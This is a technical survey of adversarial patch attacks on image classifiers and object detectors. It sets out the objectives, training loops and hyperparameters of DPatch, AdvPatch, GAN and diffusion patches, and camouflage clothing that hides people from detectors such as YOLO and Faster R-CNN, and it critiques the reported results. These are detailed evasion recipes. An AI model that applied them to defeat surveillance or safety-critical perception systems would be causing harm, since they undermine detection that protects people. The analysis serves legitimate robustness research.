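maximise E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ] over p

Here ŷ is the class the attacker wants, and A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted in at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, so one patch has to work in any scene, which makes it a universal patch. In a demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch lying on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

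A classifier gives one label to the whole image, so the patch only has to be more salient than everything else in view. A detector can report both a toaster and a banana, so Brown and colleagues expected it to classify the patch as a toaster without affecting the rest of the image. When Liu, Yang and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into a photograph, Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects.

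DPatch attributes the toaster patch's failure to the number of targets. Faster R-CNN scores about 20,000 candidate regions, and to hide every object, a patch has to affect all the regions that cover one. This explanation is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't rule out another. Brown and colleagues had optimised the toaster patch on classifiers, and that alone might explain why it failed on a detector.

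### Labelling the patch as the only object

DPatch uses the detector's whole training loss L, which covers both boxes and classes. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a class yₜ and solves

minimise E[ L(A(x, s, P); yₜ, Bₜ) ] over P

where A(x, s, P) is the image x with the patch P pasted in at position s, and Bₜ is the box around the patch itself. The training loop has five steps:

1. Fill the patch with random values.
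2. Paste it into a training image. By default, the patch measures 40 × 40 pixels and sits in the top left corner. In a variant, its position changes at random from one iteration to the next.
3. Replace the image's true labels with a single row: the position, width and height of the patch, and the chosen class.
4. Run the detector, compute its loss against this row, and back-propagate to the pixels.
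5. Change the patch pixels to lower the loss, leaving the detector and the rest of the image alone. Then return to step 2 with the same patch and another image.

For a patch that should look like a person, the row is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15], where 15 is the class number for "person".

Suppose a photograph shows a dog at some distance from the patch. The anchors that fit the dog would count as objects under the true labels, but they count as background under the false label because they don't overlap the patch. A high object score on the dog therefore adds to the loss. The detector's weights are fixed, so the optimisation can lower that score only by changing the patch. The patch can affect the score from a distance because the detector's features draw on wide areas of the image. The anchor that best fits the patch counts as an object, so raising its score lowers the loss. The second stage of Faster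 R-CNN adds a penalty for predicting any class other than the chosen one at the patch, or any class other than background elsewhere. If the optimisation fully succeeds, the detector finds only the patch.

YOLO has no region proposals, but the same labels work for it. The loss falls when the grid cell that contains the patch has a high confidence score and all other cells have low ones.

To check this account, Liu, Yang and colleagues recorded where the candidate regions fell across the test images. Without a patch, YOLO's regions were spread over all the grid cells, but a patch in the top left corner concentrated them in the first two. Faster R-CNN's regions also shifted towards the patch.

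The optimisation doesn't always get both the class and the box right. For a "bike" patch trained against Faster R-CNN, the class loss fell to about zero but the box loss stayed high, so the detector reported a bike in the wrong place. DPatch still counts this as a success because the aim is to disable the detector, not to locate the patch.

### What does the untargeted version optimise?

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the untargeted attack. Its formula is

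maximise E[ L(A(x, s, P); ŷ, B̂) ] over P

with ŷ and B̂ defined as the true class and the true box. This is ordinary general disruption. But according to the description of the training loop, the untargeted attack uses the row for the patch's own box, with the class set to 0.

An attacker who combined the two by raising the loss against the patch's row would push the anchor on the patch towards "background" and the anchors everywhere else towards "object". This might lower mAP by creating false boxes, but it would drive regions away from the patch, whereas the paper says that the patch works by attracting them.

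The formula makes sense if the attacker keeps the true labels and ignores the 0. The training loop makes sense if the attacker lowers the loss, as in the targeted attack, with 0 as the class. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, adopted the second reading. They write DPatch's update as

P ← P − α · ∇L(A(x, s, P); y′)

where y′ is the crafted label, and they remark that both versions of DPatch need one.

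On that reading, 0 probably means "background" for Faster R-CNN. "Person" is the fifteenth of the 20 classes in the paper's results, so the numbering seems to start at 1, which leaves 0 free. The patch would then attract the region proposal network's proposals, and the second stage would classify them as background. For YOLO, which has no background class, the meaning of 0 is unclear.

### The 2018 results

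Liu, Yang and colleagues tested DPatch on Pascal VOC 2007 with the same detectors that they had used to make the patches. The scores are mAP:

| Detector | No patch | Untargeted DPatch | Targeted DPatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 75.10 | 2.90 | 0.98 |
| YOLO | 65.70 | 0.00 | 1.85 |

These are white-box results. The paper's description of DPatch as a "black-box" attack rests on separate tests with other detectors and datasets.

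The text and tables disagree in several places. According to the abstract, DPatch lowers both detectors' scores to below 1%, but only two of the four attacked scores are that low. The text gives a score of 0 for the untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, but the table gives 2.90. The default patch is 40 × 40 pixels, but the targeted patch that produced the 0.98 score is 20 × 20 and targets the class "tv".

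Two of the reported averages don't match the class scores either. For the untargeted attack on YOLO, the reported average is 0.00, but the 20 class scores average 3.4, which Lee and Kolter quote as the paper's result. For the targeted attack on Faster R-CNN, the reported average is 0.98, but the class scores average 1.44.

The errors don't matter much because of how VOC 2007 computes average precision. It samples precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1. If the highest-ranked box of a class is correct but the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the objects, the class scores 1 at the first level and 0 at the other ten, which averages to 1/11, or 9.09%. Seven classes in the untargeted YOLO test score 9.1, and together they account for nearly all of the 3.4 average. The detector probably found a few objects in each of those classes and missed the rest, so it was close to useless whichever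 average is right.

The choice of target class makes a much larger difference. After about 200,000 iterations against Faster R-CNN, a "cow" patch reduced mAP to 0.38 and the "tv" patch reduced it to 0.98, but a "bike" patch reduced it only to 24.72 and a "boat" patch to 33.50. The headline result therefore comes from one of the two most effective classes of the four.

The evidence that location doesn't matter comes from the weaker "bike" patch. Faster R-CNN scored 25.14 with the patch in a fixed position and 25.51 with it in random positions. Because these scores are close, the DPatch paper concludes that an attacker can put the patch anywhere. The comparison doesn't show whether a patch that cuts the score to almost nothing from one corner would work equally well elsewhere.

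### Pixels that no image can contain

A more serious problem with all these figures is that, according to Lee and Kolter, DPatch never clips the patch to the valid range of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel may reach 5 or −3 if the gradient keeps pushing it in one direction. A detector can process such values because it receives the image as an array of numbers, but image files cannot store them in the normal range, printers cannot reproduce them, and cameras cannot record them.

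Removing the limit on pixel values makes an attack stronger. To first order, a pixel value that changes ten times as much has ten times the effect on the loss. A 40 × 40 colour patch has 4,800 values. If each could change by 10 instead of 1, the patch would have the same first-order effect as a valid patch of about 126 × 126 pixels with similar gradients. This can't serve as a correction factor, because detectors are not linear and Liu, Yang and colleagues don't report how far their values went outside the valid range. The 2018 scores come from an attack that could feed arbitrary numbers into the detector, so they are poor evidence of what a real 40 × 40 patch can do.

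### Lee and Kolter's corrected attack

Lee and Kolter's attack keeps the true labels and raises the loss:

maximise E[ L(A(P, x, t); y) ] over P

where y contains the real boxes and classes, and t is a random transformation of the patch. They ran it against YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO, on COCO images of 416 × 416 pixels. One iteration works as follows:

1. Draw an image together with its true labels.
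2. Transform the patch at random. It rotates by up to 10° in the plane of the image and tilts by up to 5° about the other two axes. Its side is between 80 and 120 pixels, and its brightness changes by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6.
3. Paste it at a random position where it fits completely into the image.
4. Compute the detector's ordinary loss against the true labels and back-propagate through the transformation to the patch.
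5. Update the patch:

P ← clip( P + α · sign(∇L(A(P, x, t); y)) )

where "clip" returns every value to the range from 0 to 1.

This is masked PGD with random transformations, a combination known as expectation over transformation. Without the transformations, the patch might work only at one exact size, angle and brightness, which would make it of little use when printed. Lee and Kolter also used a momentum of 0.9, although their formula leaves it out, and kept the best patch from five random starts.

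They compared their attack with DPatch twice. In the first comparison, neither method clipped its pixels, and a patch of 120 × 120 pixels stayed in the top left corner. The second added clipping and the random transformations to both methods. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, with two settings for the lowest confidence at which a box still counts:

| Patch on YOLOv3 | Minimum confidence 0.001 | Minimum confidence 0.5 |
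| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped and transformed | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped and transformed | 13.8 | 7.2 |

When its pixels were kept valid and random transformations were applied, DPatch left the detector with about 70% of its clean score at the lower setting. Lee and Kolter describe this patch as only marginally better than a random image. Their own patch left about a quarter of the clean score at that setting, reducing it from 55.4 to 13.8. At the other setting, it reduced the score from 40.9 to 7.2. In their conclusion, they claim a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but this combines the clean score from one setting with the attacked score from the other.

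The rise in DPatch's score from 9.21 to 39.6 can't all be attributed to clipping, because the patch in the second comparison also moved, rotated, changed brightness and was often smaller, which all make an attack harder. Lee and Kolter's score rose from 0.25 to 13.8 under the same changes. A test with clipping alone would separate its effect from the others.

### Why did the true labels work better?

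Lee and Kolter often saw the detector find the patch with high confidence and still find the other objects. They suspect that DPatch's loss is the cause. The false labels contain only the patch's box, and in YOLO a single cell is responsible for it. Once the detector recognises the patch, the largest part of the loss is gone. If the detector still finds a dog, the loss includes a penalty for the dog's confidence score but none for its box or class, because the false labels contain no dog to compare them with. The loss can therefore become small while the detector still reports the dog.

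With the true labels, each real object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector misses them all, so the loss matches the attacker's goal much more closely. This may also explain why the 2018 "bike" patch worked poorly. Its class loss had fallen to about zero, but the detector kept a third of its accuracy.

The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the methods also differed in their update steps, with DPatch following the raw gradient and Lee and Kolter following its sign. Lee and Kolter tried other learning rates, decay schedules and random starts for DPatch, with little benefit, so bad tuning is unlikely to explain its weaker results. But they don't report results for DPatch's false labels with sign steps, which would show how much of the gain comes from the labels.

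Their patch attracted most of the candidate regions, as Liu, Yang and colleagues had observed with DPatch, although the new loss doesn't label the patch as an object. The patch also developed zebra-like stripes. Zebra had the lowest score of any class, 1.27 at the lower confidence setting, perhaps because the detector reported a false zebra at the patch in many images and ranked it above the real ones. Cars had the highest score, 34.69.

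Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam running YOLOv3. It suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch was steady. The effect weakened with distance. At the side of the picture, the patch had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed on those the detector found with enough confidence. They present this test in pictures and a video and give no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work in a room but not how often it does.

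### DPatch and RobustDPatch in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, contains two attacks, DPatch and RobustDPatch. Neither is exactly the 2018 method, and a researcher who reports a result for "DPatch" may have used either.

ART's DPatch accepts a target label for the targeted attack or the images' true labels for the untargeted one. The untargeted option therefore corresponds to the 2018 formula, not to the row with class 0. If it raises the loss on those labels, it is closer to Lee and Kolter's objective than to the DPatch they criticised. The documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, lists a default patch of 40 × 40 pixels, 500 steps and a learning rate of 5.0, but it doesn't include the update rule or whether the attack clips the patch. Those details have to come from the source code of the relevant release.

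RobustDPatch follows Lee and Kolter in using sign gradients and random transformations, though the transformations are not the same. It can crop the image, rotate it by multiples of 90° and change its brightness. Lee and Kolter instead rotated the patch by small angles, resized it and moved it around. What's more, the default settings switch all of ART's transformations off:

| | Lee and Kolter | RobustDPatch with default settings |
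| --- | --- | --- |
| Step | Sign of the gradient | Sign of the gradient |
| Patch position | Random | Top left corner |
| Patch size | 80 to 120 pixels, random | 40 pixels, fixed |
| Rotation | Up to 10°, random | None |
| Brightness | Factor of 0.4 to 1.6, random | Unchanged |
| Cropping | None | None |

A researcher who runs RobustDPatch without changing these settings tests a patch that sits in one fixed corner and has not been trained for changes in angle or light. The default learning rate of 5.0 is also meant for pixel values from 0 to 255. With sign steps, it equals five levels on that scale, but five times the entire range on a scale from 0 to 1.

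DPatch's behaviour also depends on the release. Release notes reproduced by PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, list a change to DPatch's initialisation in version 1.4.2 for images on scales other than 0 to 255. Version 1.5 added RobustDPatch. Release notes from Safety CLI record a fix for a bug in which DPatch "did not update the patch, being optimised, onto" what were presumably the training images. If so, the affected releases computed gradients on images with an outdated patch. The attack would then have repeated much the same step, and a defence could have looked strong only because of the bug.

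RobustDPatch had its own bug, which the developers fixed in the release after 1.10.1, according to Safety CLI. The attack has to undo each random transformation before applying the gradient to the patch, and it did this incorrectly for images stored with the colour channels first, as they are in the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch. The bug probably had no effect with the transformations switched off, but with rotation or cropping it could have applied gradients to the wrong pixels.

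## What other methods generate patches against detectors?

DPatch trains one patch on many images and uses the detector's whole training loss. Other methods change one or both of these choices. An attacker can compute a new patch for each image, or train a single patch only to lower the detector's confidence when it detects people. Some attackers also want the patch to look like an ordinary camouflage jacket or a picture of a dog, which restricts the patterns they can use.

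### A new patch for every image

Masked PGD, the sign-gradient attack confined to a patch, starts from scratch on each image. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu and colleagues pick a random location l in the image x and then look for the patch P that solves

maximise L(A(x, l, P); y) over P

where A again pastes the patch into the image and y contains the true labels. Lee and Kolter's objective is the same, except that it averages the loss over many images and random placements, as a universal patch requires. Liu and colleagues call the per-image attack "strictly stronger" than a universal one. An attacker who can make a new patch for each image could always reuse the universal patch, so the best patch for that image must do at least as well.

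Suppose there are two images and three candidate patches. The first patch raises the loss by 5 on the first image and by 1 on the second, the second patch does the reverse, and the third raises it by 4 on both. A universal attacker must use the same patch on both images, so it picks the third and gains 4 on average. A per-image attacker uses the first patch on the first image and the second patch on the second, and gains 5 on average.

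This argument depends on both attackers having the same patch size, pixel range and loss, and on each finding the best patch available. PGD may not find it in 200 steps, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a lower mAP. A well-trained universal patch could therefore beat a badly tuned masked PGD attack.

Per-image patches also take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues ran 200 steps on each of 1,000 images and repeated the test with three sets of random locations, or 600,000 gradient computations for one patch size. An intruder can't use such patches, because the attack needs the finished image before it can start. Masked PGD is mainly useful for testing a detector under very bad conditions.

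*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generates patches for adversarial training and uses gradients to guide their placement. It puts a square at a random position in each object's box, divides the square into a grid, and keeps only the half of the cells with the largest average gradient. To first order, these are the cells where a change of a given size raises the loss most. Choosing them takes a single backward pass, so it requires much less computation than trying locations one by one.

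### Hiding people with one printed patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a universal patch with a narrower goal than DPatch's: the detector should miss the person who carries it. The patch, now usually called AdvPatch, is a square of about 40 × 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. The attack on YOLOv2 minimises a sum of three terms:

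L = L(obj) + a · L(nps) + b · L(tv)

The weights a and b come from experiments.

L(obj) is the highest objectness score in the image, where objectness is YOLOv2's estimate of the probability that a box contains any object. Because only the maximum counts, each image provides a gradient for one box at a time, much like an attack on the output of NMS. The optimiser, Adam, probably reduces this problem because it averages past gradients. It also gives each pixel its own step size.

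L(tv) is the total variation, which measures how rough the patch is:

L(tv) = Σ √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² )

The sum compares each pixel p(i,j) with its neighbours in the next row and the next column. The term is zero for a patch of one colour. In a black-and-white chequerboard, each pixel differs by 1 from both neighbours and adds √2, or about 1.4. Smooth patterns should survive a camera's blur better than pixel-sized noise.

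L(nps) is the non-printability score:

L(nps) = Σ min |p − c|, with the minimum over all colours c in C

C is a set of colours that a common printer can produce. Each pixel adds its distance from the nearest colour in C to L(nps), so a patch made entirely of these colours scores zero. Unlike the clipping in masked PGD, L(tv) and L(nps) set no hard limits, so the patch can keep a sharp edge or an unprintable colour if that lowers the objectness score enough.

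Thys and colleagues trained the patch on Inria, a set of pedestrian photographs. They first ran YOLOv2 on the images to find the people, so they needed no labels. Then they pasted the patch at a fixed position relative to each person's box, with random noise, random changes in size, brightness and contrast, and a rotation of up to 20° either way. They tried three versions of the first term and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found in the test images, taking its own detections on clean images as correct:

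| Patch | People still detected |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower objectness × "person" score | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower objectness alone | 26.46% |

The noise patch hid about 13% of the people by covering part of them, so the optimised pattern accounts for only part of the drop to 26.46%. Training on the "person" score tended to make the detector assign people to another class instead of missing them. One patch trained on the product of the two scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Thys and colleagues consider such a patch less likely to work on detectors that have no teddy-bear class.

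Most failures occurred when the patch was off-centre, because training had always placed it in the middle of the person. A printed copy also worked in video if people held it in the right position, but the paper gives no success rate for that test.

### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

A guard would notice someone carrying AdvPatch. To get a less conspicuous patch, an attacker can have an image generator draw it. The generator G turns a set of numbers z into a picture, and the attack solves

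minimise L(G(z)) over z

If G produces a dog for almost any z, the patch should still look like a dog at the end.

In 2021, Hu, Kung and colleagues published a patch attack that uses the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the procedure. The attack generates a patch from a random input z, pastes it into an image and runs the detector. It then passes the gradient back through the detector and the generator to update z.

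An attacker without access to the gradient can search for a GAN's input z by trial and error. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) adds different random noise to many copies of z, generates a patch from each, and uses the results to estimate which change to z would improve the attack. But a GAN can only generate the kinds of object it was trained on, and *AdvART* (2023) shows that the search doesn't always produce a natural-looking picture.

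Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes pictures from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. They generate a first patch from a prompt such as "dog". In each iteration, the attack adds noise to the patch up to half of the model's full noise level, removes it in three steps under the same prompt, and pastes the result onto people. The gradient then passes back through the three steps. With too little noise, the search has few new directions to try. With too much, the gradient vanishes. (*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a similar search.)

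The natural look costs attack strength, because a generator can produce only a small part of all possible patches, and the most damaging ones are probably not among them. Lin and colleagues compared the three kinds of patch on YOLOv2, with the detector's clean score set to 100, and asked 114 people which patches looked natural:

| Patch | mAP under attack | Votes for "natural" |
| --- | --- | --- |
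| AdvPatch | 2.68 | 2.63% |
| GAN | 12.06 | 14.03% |
| Diffusion | 11.62 | 69.29% |

The detector scored about nine points higher with either natural-looking patch than with AdvPatch. Part of this gap may come from the diffusion attack's loss, the product of objectness and "person" score, which worked less well than objectness alone in the AdvPatch tests. A score of 12 is still very low compared with the 62.74 that YOLOv2 scored when the patch was an unoptimised dog picture.

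*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes a general trade-off between how well a patch escapes human notice and how well it attacks. The table supports this for the step from free pixels to a generator, but not for the step from GAN to diffusion, where the patch became far more natural and no weaker. The text prompt didn't seem to weaken the attack either. On a small version of YOLOv4, patches made with a prompt throughout scored 7.75 (car) and 8.45 (dog). When Lin and colleagues dropped the prompt after the first picture, the patch lost its natural look but had a similar score of 8.21.

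Printing weakened the attack. On T-shirts worn by two people about two metres from the camera, the patch reduced mAP to 23.33 indoors and 22.72 outdoors.

### Thin lines instead of a square

An attacker who wants to change few pixels can spread them across the object. In *DPAttack*, Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) draw thin lines across each object, in a grid or a star-like shape, and optimise only the pixels on the lines. They entered the attack in a competition that allowed fewer than ten patches per image and changes to less than 2% of the pixels. In a 500 × 500 image, their 2 × 2 grid covers about 0.87% of the pixels, as many as a solid 47 × 47 square. Because the lines cross the whole object, they reach more of the detector's features than the square would.

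The attack lowers the loss

L = Σ max(0, s − t)

where s is the score of one class in one candidate box and t is the score below which the detector ignores it. Boxes already below t add nothing, so the attack works only on those that still count, and it stops when none are left. The updates are the same sign steps as in masked PGD, again with a new pattern for every image.

With the 2 × 2 grid, DPAttack removed every box in 100% of images for YOLOv4 but in only 61.5% for Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's finer feature map and to its second stage, which pools features from the whole proposal, so altering a few of them has less effect. A 3 × 3 grid raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 86.5%.

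These rates may come from a small sample. The paper describes 1,000 test images, but nearly all the success rates for single shapes match a whole number out of 52. The competition score also suggests this. If the 2 × 2 grid had succeeded on all 1,000 images, its total under the paper's formula would be about 1,565, but the reported total is 1,457.

### Clothes that work from every side

A patch on the chest fails when the wearer turns around. Covering the clothes with copies of AdvPatch only partly solves this, because the camera then sees fragments of several copies. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) cut random squares from such a tiling, and YOLOv2's average precision rose from 0.352 with the intact patch to 0.827.

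AdvTexture is meant to fool a detector whichever part of the pattern the camera captures. The method first trains a generator that can draw a texture of any size, using a loss that lowers the detector's confidence and penalises roughness. It then freezes the generator and searches for the best small block of input values, which wraps around at the edges so that copies join without seams. Random squares from the finished texture lowered the detector's average precision to 0.362, almost as low as the intact AdvPatch did.

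In the physical test, three people in AdvTexture clothes turned in a circle two metres from a camera. The average attack success rate was 74.3% on YOLOv2 and 93.0% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 8.7% and 0% for a random texture. The amount of cloth mattered a good deal, with a dress reaching 89.3% and a skirt 28.7%.

The optimisation of AdvTexture still works on flat patches, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) notes. In a later attack, AdvCaT, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, instead render a 3D model of a dressed person and restrict the clothes to camouflage patterns. Each colour k has several control points b on the cloth, and its weight at a point x is

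w(k, x) = Σ exp( −‖x − b‖ / r )

The sum runs over the control points of colour k, and r sets how gradually one colour changes to another. The probability of a colour at x is its share of the total weight, so it usually depends most on nearby control points. The attack then picks the colour using a smooth approximation to a random draw, so gradients can reach the control points and move them. It also stretches and warps the clothes at random during training. Adding this warping raised the rate at which the printed clothes fooled Faster R-CNN from 19.27% to 85.94%.

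AdvCaT's paper also casts doubt on earlier results for clothing. An attack usually succeeds if no predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person. But a detector that draws a much too large box around someone has still noticed them. Lower thresholds count such boxes as detections. The attack success rates below are for rendered clothes and Faster R-CNN, with AdvPatch and the GAN patch tiled over the fabric:

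| Pattern | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch | 85.97% | 75.80% | 72.27% | 69.33% |
| GAN patch | 67.40% | 45.41% | 43.66% | 42.47% |
| AdvTexture | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| AdvCaT | 99.52% | 99.40% | 99.21% | 95.18% |

In this test, AdvTexture mostly made the bounding boxes inaccurate and seldom hid the person from the detector. Its physical tests used a threshold of 0.5, so their results may overstate how often the wearers went undetected.

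*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. AdvPatch left YOLOv2 with 35.2% of its clean score in the AdvTexture tests but only 2.68% in Lin and colleagues' tests, although both used the Inria test images. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to remove such differences by rendering 23 physical attacks in a driving simulator under identical weather, light and camera angles.

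### A patch for changing distances

When a person with a patch walks towards a camera, the patch is small and blurred at first, and later may be so close that only part of it fits into the picture. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) addresses both problems. Its patch is self-similar (parts of it resemble the whole), so a close-up of one part can still contain the pattern that fools the detector. Training also includes simulated blur. The patch repeats its pattern at several sizes, whereas AdvTexture repeats its pattern across the cloth at one size. The abstract reports a high success rate on several detectors but gives no figure, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

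### Same attack or different attack?

Two attacks with different names may differ only in how they update the pixels. The benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* lists 13 attack methods, which cover ten distinct attacks. Three of the methods are versions of T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, with Adam, momentum or PGD updates. Two others are AdvTexture with and without its generator.

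The benchmark also used FID to measure how far the patches lie from clean images. For patches made against Faster R-CNN and a DETR variant, the free-pixel attacks, which don't aim for a natural look, had similar scores, while the GAN and diffusion patches scored differently. AdvTexture's patch for YOLOv2 was an exception to this similarity. The scores are only rough evidence that the free-pixel methods produce similar patterns, because two patches can be equally far from clean images without resembling each other.

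In the table, "optimiser only" means the attack solves the same problem as masked PGD with a different update rule. "Free pixels" means the objective or training changes, but the attack still sets each pixel of a patch directly.

| Method | Goal | Made for | Constraint | Optimiser | Difference from masked PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked PGD | General disruption | One image | Valid pixel values | Sign steps | – |
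| Masked MI-FGSM | General disruption | One image | Valid pixel values | Sign steps on a running sum | Optimiser only |
| DPatch (2018) | Patch as the only detection | Many images | None | Raw gradient steps | Free pixels |
| Lee and Kolter | General disruption | Many images | Valid pixel values | Sign steps with momentum | Free pixels |
| AdvPatch | Hiding people | Many images | Penalties for roughness and unprintable colours | Adam | Free pixels, but smoother |
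| GAN patch | Hiding people | Many images | Output of a GAN | Gradient steps on z | Different image: a natural-looking picture |
| Diffusion patch | Hiding people | Many images | Output of a diffusion model | Adam | Different image: a natural-looking picture |
| DPAttack | Hiding all objects | One image | Under 2% of pixels | Sign steps | Different image: thin lines |
| AdvTexture | Hiding people | Many images | Seamless repetition | Adam | Different image: a repeating texture |
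| AdvCaT | Hiding people | Many images | Camouflage shapes in a few colours | Gradient steps through a 3D renderer | Different image: camouflage |
| Self-similar patch | Working at changing distances | Many images | Parts resemble the whole | Training with simulated blur | Different image: a pattern repeated at several sizes |

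## How are the steps, step size, decay factor and patch size chosen?

Attacks with the same name can differ widely in strength, depending on their settings. Masked PGD, for example, can run for ten steps or for 200, and its patch can fill 1% of the image or 8%. Many of the values in use come from work on image classifiers and don't always suit attacks on detectors.

### How long should the attack remember old gradients?

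The decay factor μ controls how much weight MI-FGSM gives to gradients from earlier steps. Dong and colleagues chose μ = 1 after testing values from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1. For each value, they attacked Inception v3 with ε = 16 and ten steps, then tested the resulting images on three other classifiers. On each of these, the success rate rose until about μ = 1 and then fell.

The two extremes of μ help explain the peak. At μ = 0 the attack is iterative FGSM. If μ is very large, the first gradient outweighs all later ones, so every step goes in the same direction. Ten steps of ε/10 then add up to ε, which is the same as one-step FGSM. At μ = 2 the first of ten gradients already has slightly more than half of the total weight. Both extremes transfer much worse than MI-FGSM with μ = 1, so one would expect the best value to lie between them.

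For μ below 1, the weights of past gradients form a geometric series:

1 + μ + μ² + μ³ + … = 1/(1 − μ)

The running sum therefore behaves roughly like a sum of the last 1/(1 − μ) gradients. At μ = 1 the series has no limit, and the sum covers every step so far. The table gives the share of the total weight that belongs to the newest gradient:

| μ | Memory | Newest gradient after 10 steps | Newest gradient after 200 steps |
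| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 15% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1 | All steps | 10% | 0.5% |

After ten steps, it hardly matters whether the decay factor μ is 0.99 or 1. But after 200 steps with μ = 1, the newest gradient adds very little to the sum, which comes mostly from gradients of earlier versions of the image. Pixels can also get stuck at black or white, as described earlier.

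A value of μ tuned for ten-step transfer may therefore be wrong for a 200-step white-box attack. The sweep doesn't show whether it is, because the success rate on the attacked classifier itself was 100% with and without momentum. Dong and colleagues compare computing an attack to training a model, with transfer as the counterpart of generalisation. By this analogy, they tuned μ for generalisation, whereas a white-box attacker only cares about the training loss.

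Papers use different decay factors. Lee and Kolter used a momentum of 0.9 for their printed patch, which gives a memory of ten steps. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues kept μ = 1 for patches optimised over 200 steps. With a 100 × 100 patch, an undefended Faster R-CNN scored 14.2 mAP under MI-FGSM and 14.4 under PGD, so momentum neither visibly weakened the attack nor clearly strengthened it. Without a run at 0.9, we can't tell whether a shorter memory would have made the attack stronger.

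### How far can a pixel travel?

With sign steps, a pixel value moves by α in each of T steps, so the greatest distance it can travel is α × T. What matters is how this compares with the budget. Suppose a share p of the steps goes in one direction and the rest go in the other. Ignoring clipping, the pixel ends at a distance of

α · T · (2p − 1)

from its starting value. To reach the edge of the budget, it needs

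p = ½ · (1 + ε/(αT))

Under the original rule for MI-FGSM, α = ε/T, the distance αT equals ε, so a pixel can change by the full ε only if all its steps agree (p = 100%). The patches in *Segment and Complete* used α = 0.01, T = 200 and ε = 1. A pixel could therefore travel a total of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and could go from black to white if 75% of its steps agreed. In the whole-image attacks of Li and colleagues, the distance was five times the budget, so a pixel could change by the full ε if 60% of its steps agreed.

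The rule α = ε/T also assumes that the attack starts from the clean image. With PGD's random start, a pixel that begins at −ε would have to change by 2ε to reach +ε, but T steps of size ε/T can only bring it back to its original value.

An attack can use fewer steps if each step is larger. For adversarial training, which has to attack every training image repeatedly, Liu, Levine and colleagues used 30 steps of 0.067. The total distance a pixel can move is again 2.0, but the attack needs only 15% as many gradients. Even so, one epoch on COCO took about 32 hours on ten graphics cards. The larger steps are also less precise, since a pixel crosses its whole range in 15 steps instead of 100.

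The tests of patches with smaller budgets, which are harder to see, used a different step-size rule. They kept 200 steps but set α = ε/200, so the total distance a pixel could move over all the steps fell to exactly ε. This left less room for reversals than in the main attacks, which may account for some of the difference in results between budgets.

Pixels can end up much closer to their starting values than the maximum distance allows. If a pixel's gradient changed sign at random over 200 steps of 0.01, the pixel would typically end up only √200 × 0.01, or about 0.14, from where it started. This may be why PGD patches looked less conspicuous than MI-FGSM and DPatch patches, although all three had ε = 1. Momentum suppresses reversals, which pushes more pixels to extreme values.

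### What did the sweeps over T and ε vary?

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps, T, from 1 to 10, with ε = 16 and μ = 1. As T rose, the images from iterative FGSM transferred less well, while the success rate of MI-FGSM stayed high. The step size α was ε/T, so the steps in every run added up to 16 levels, from one step of 16 to ten steps of 1.6. The results therefore show the effect of finer steps but give little evidence about runs in which the steps add up to more.

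In their sweep over the budget ε, they instead fixed the step size α at 1 and raised ε from 1 to 40, so the number of steps also grew from 1 to 40. Transfer to ResNet-152 increased roughly in proportion to ε, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker who needs a certain success rate can therefore use a smaller perturbation with momentum. Because the budget and the number of steps rose together, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the larger budget and how much from the extra gradients.

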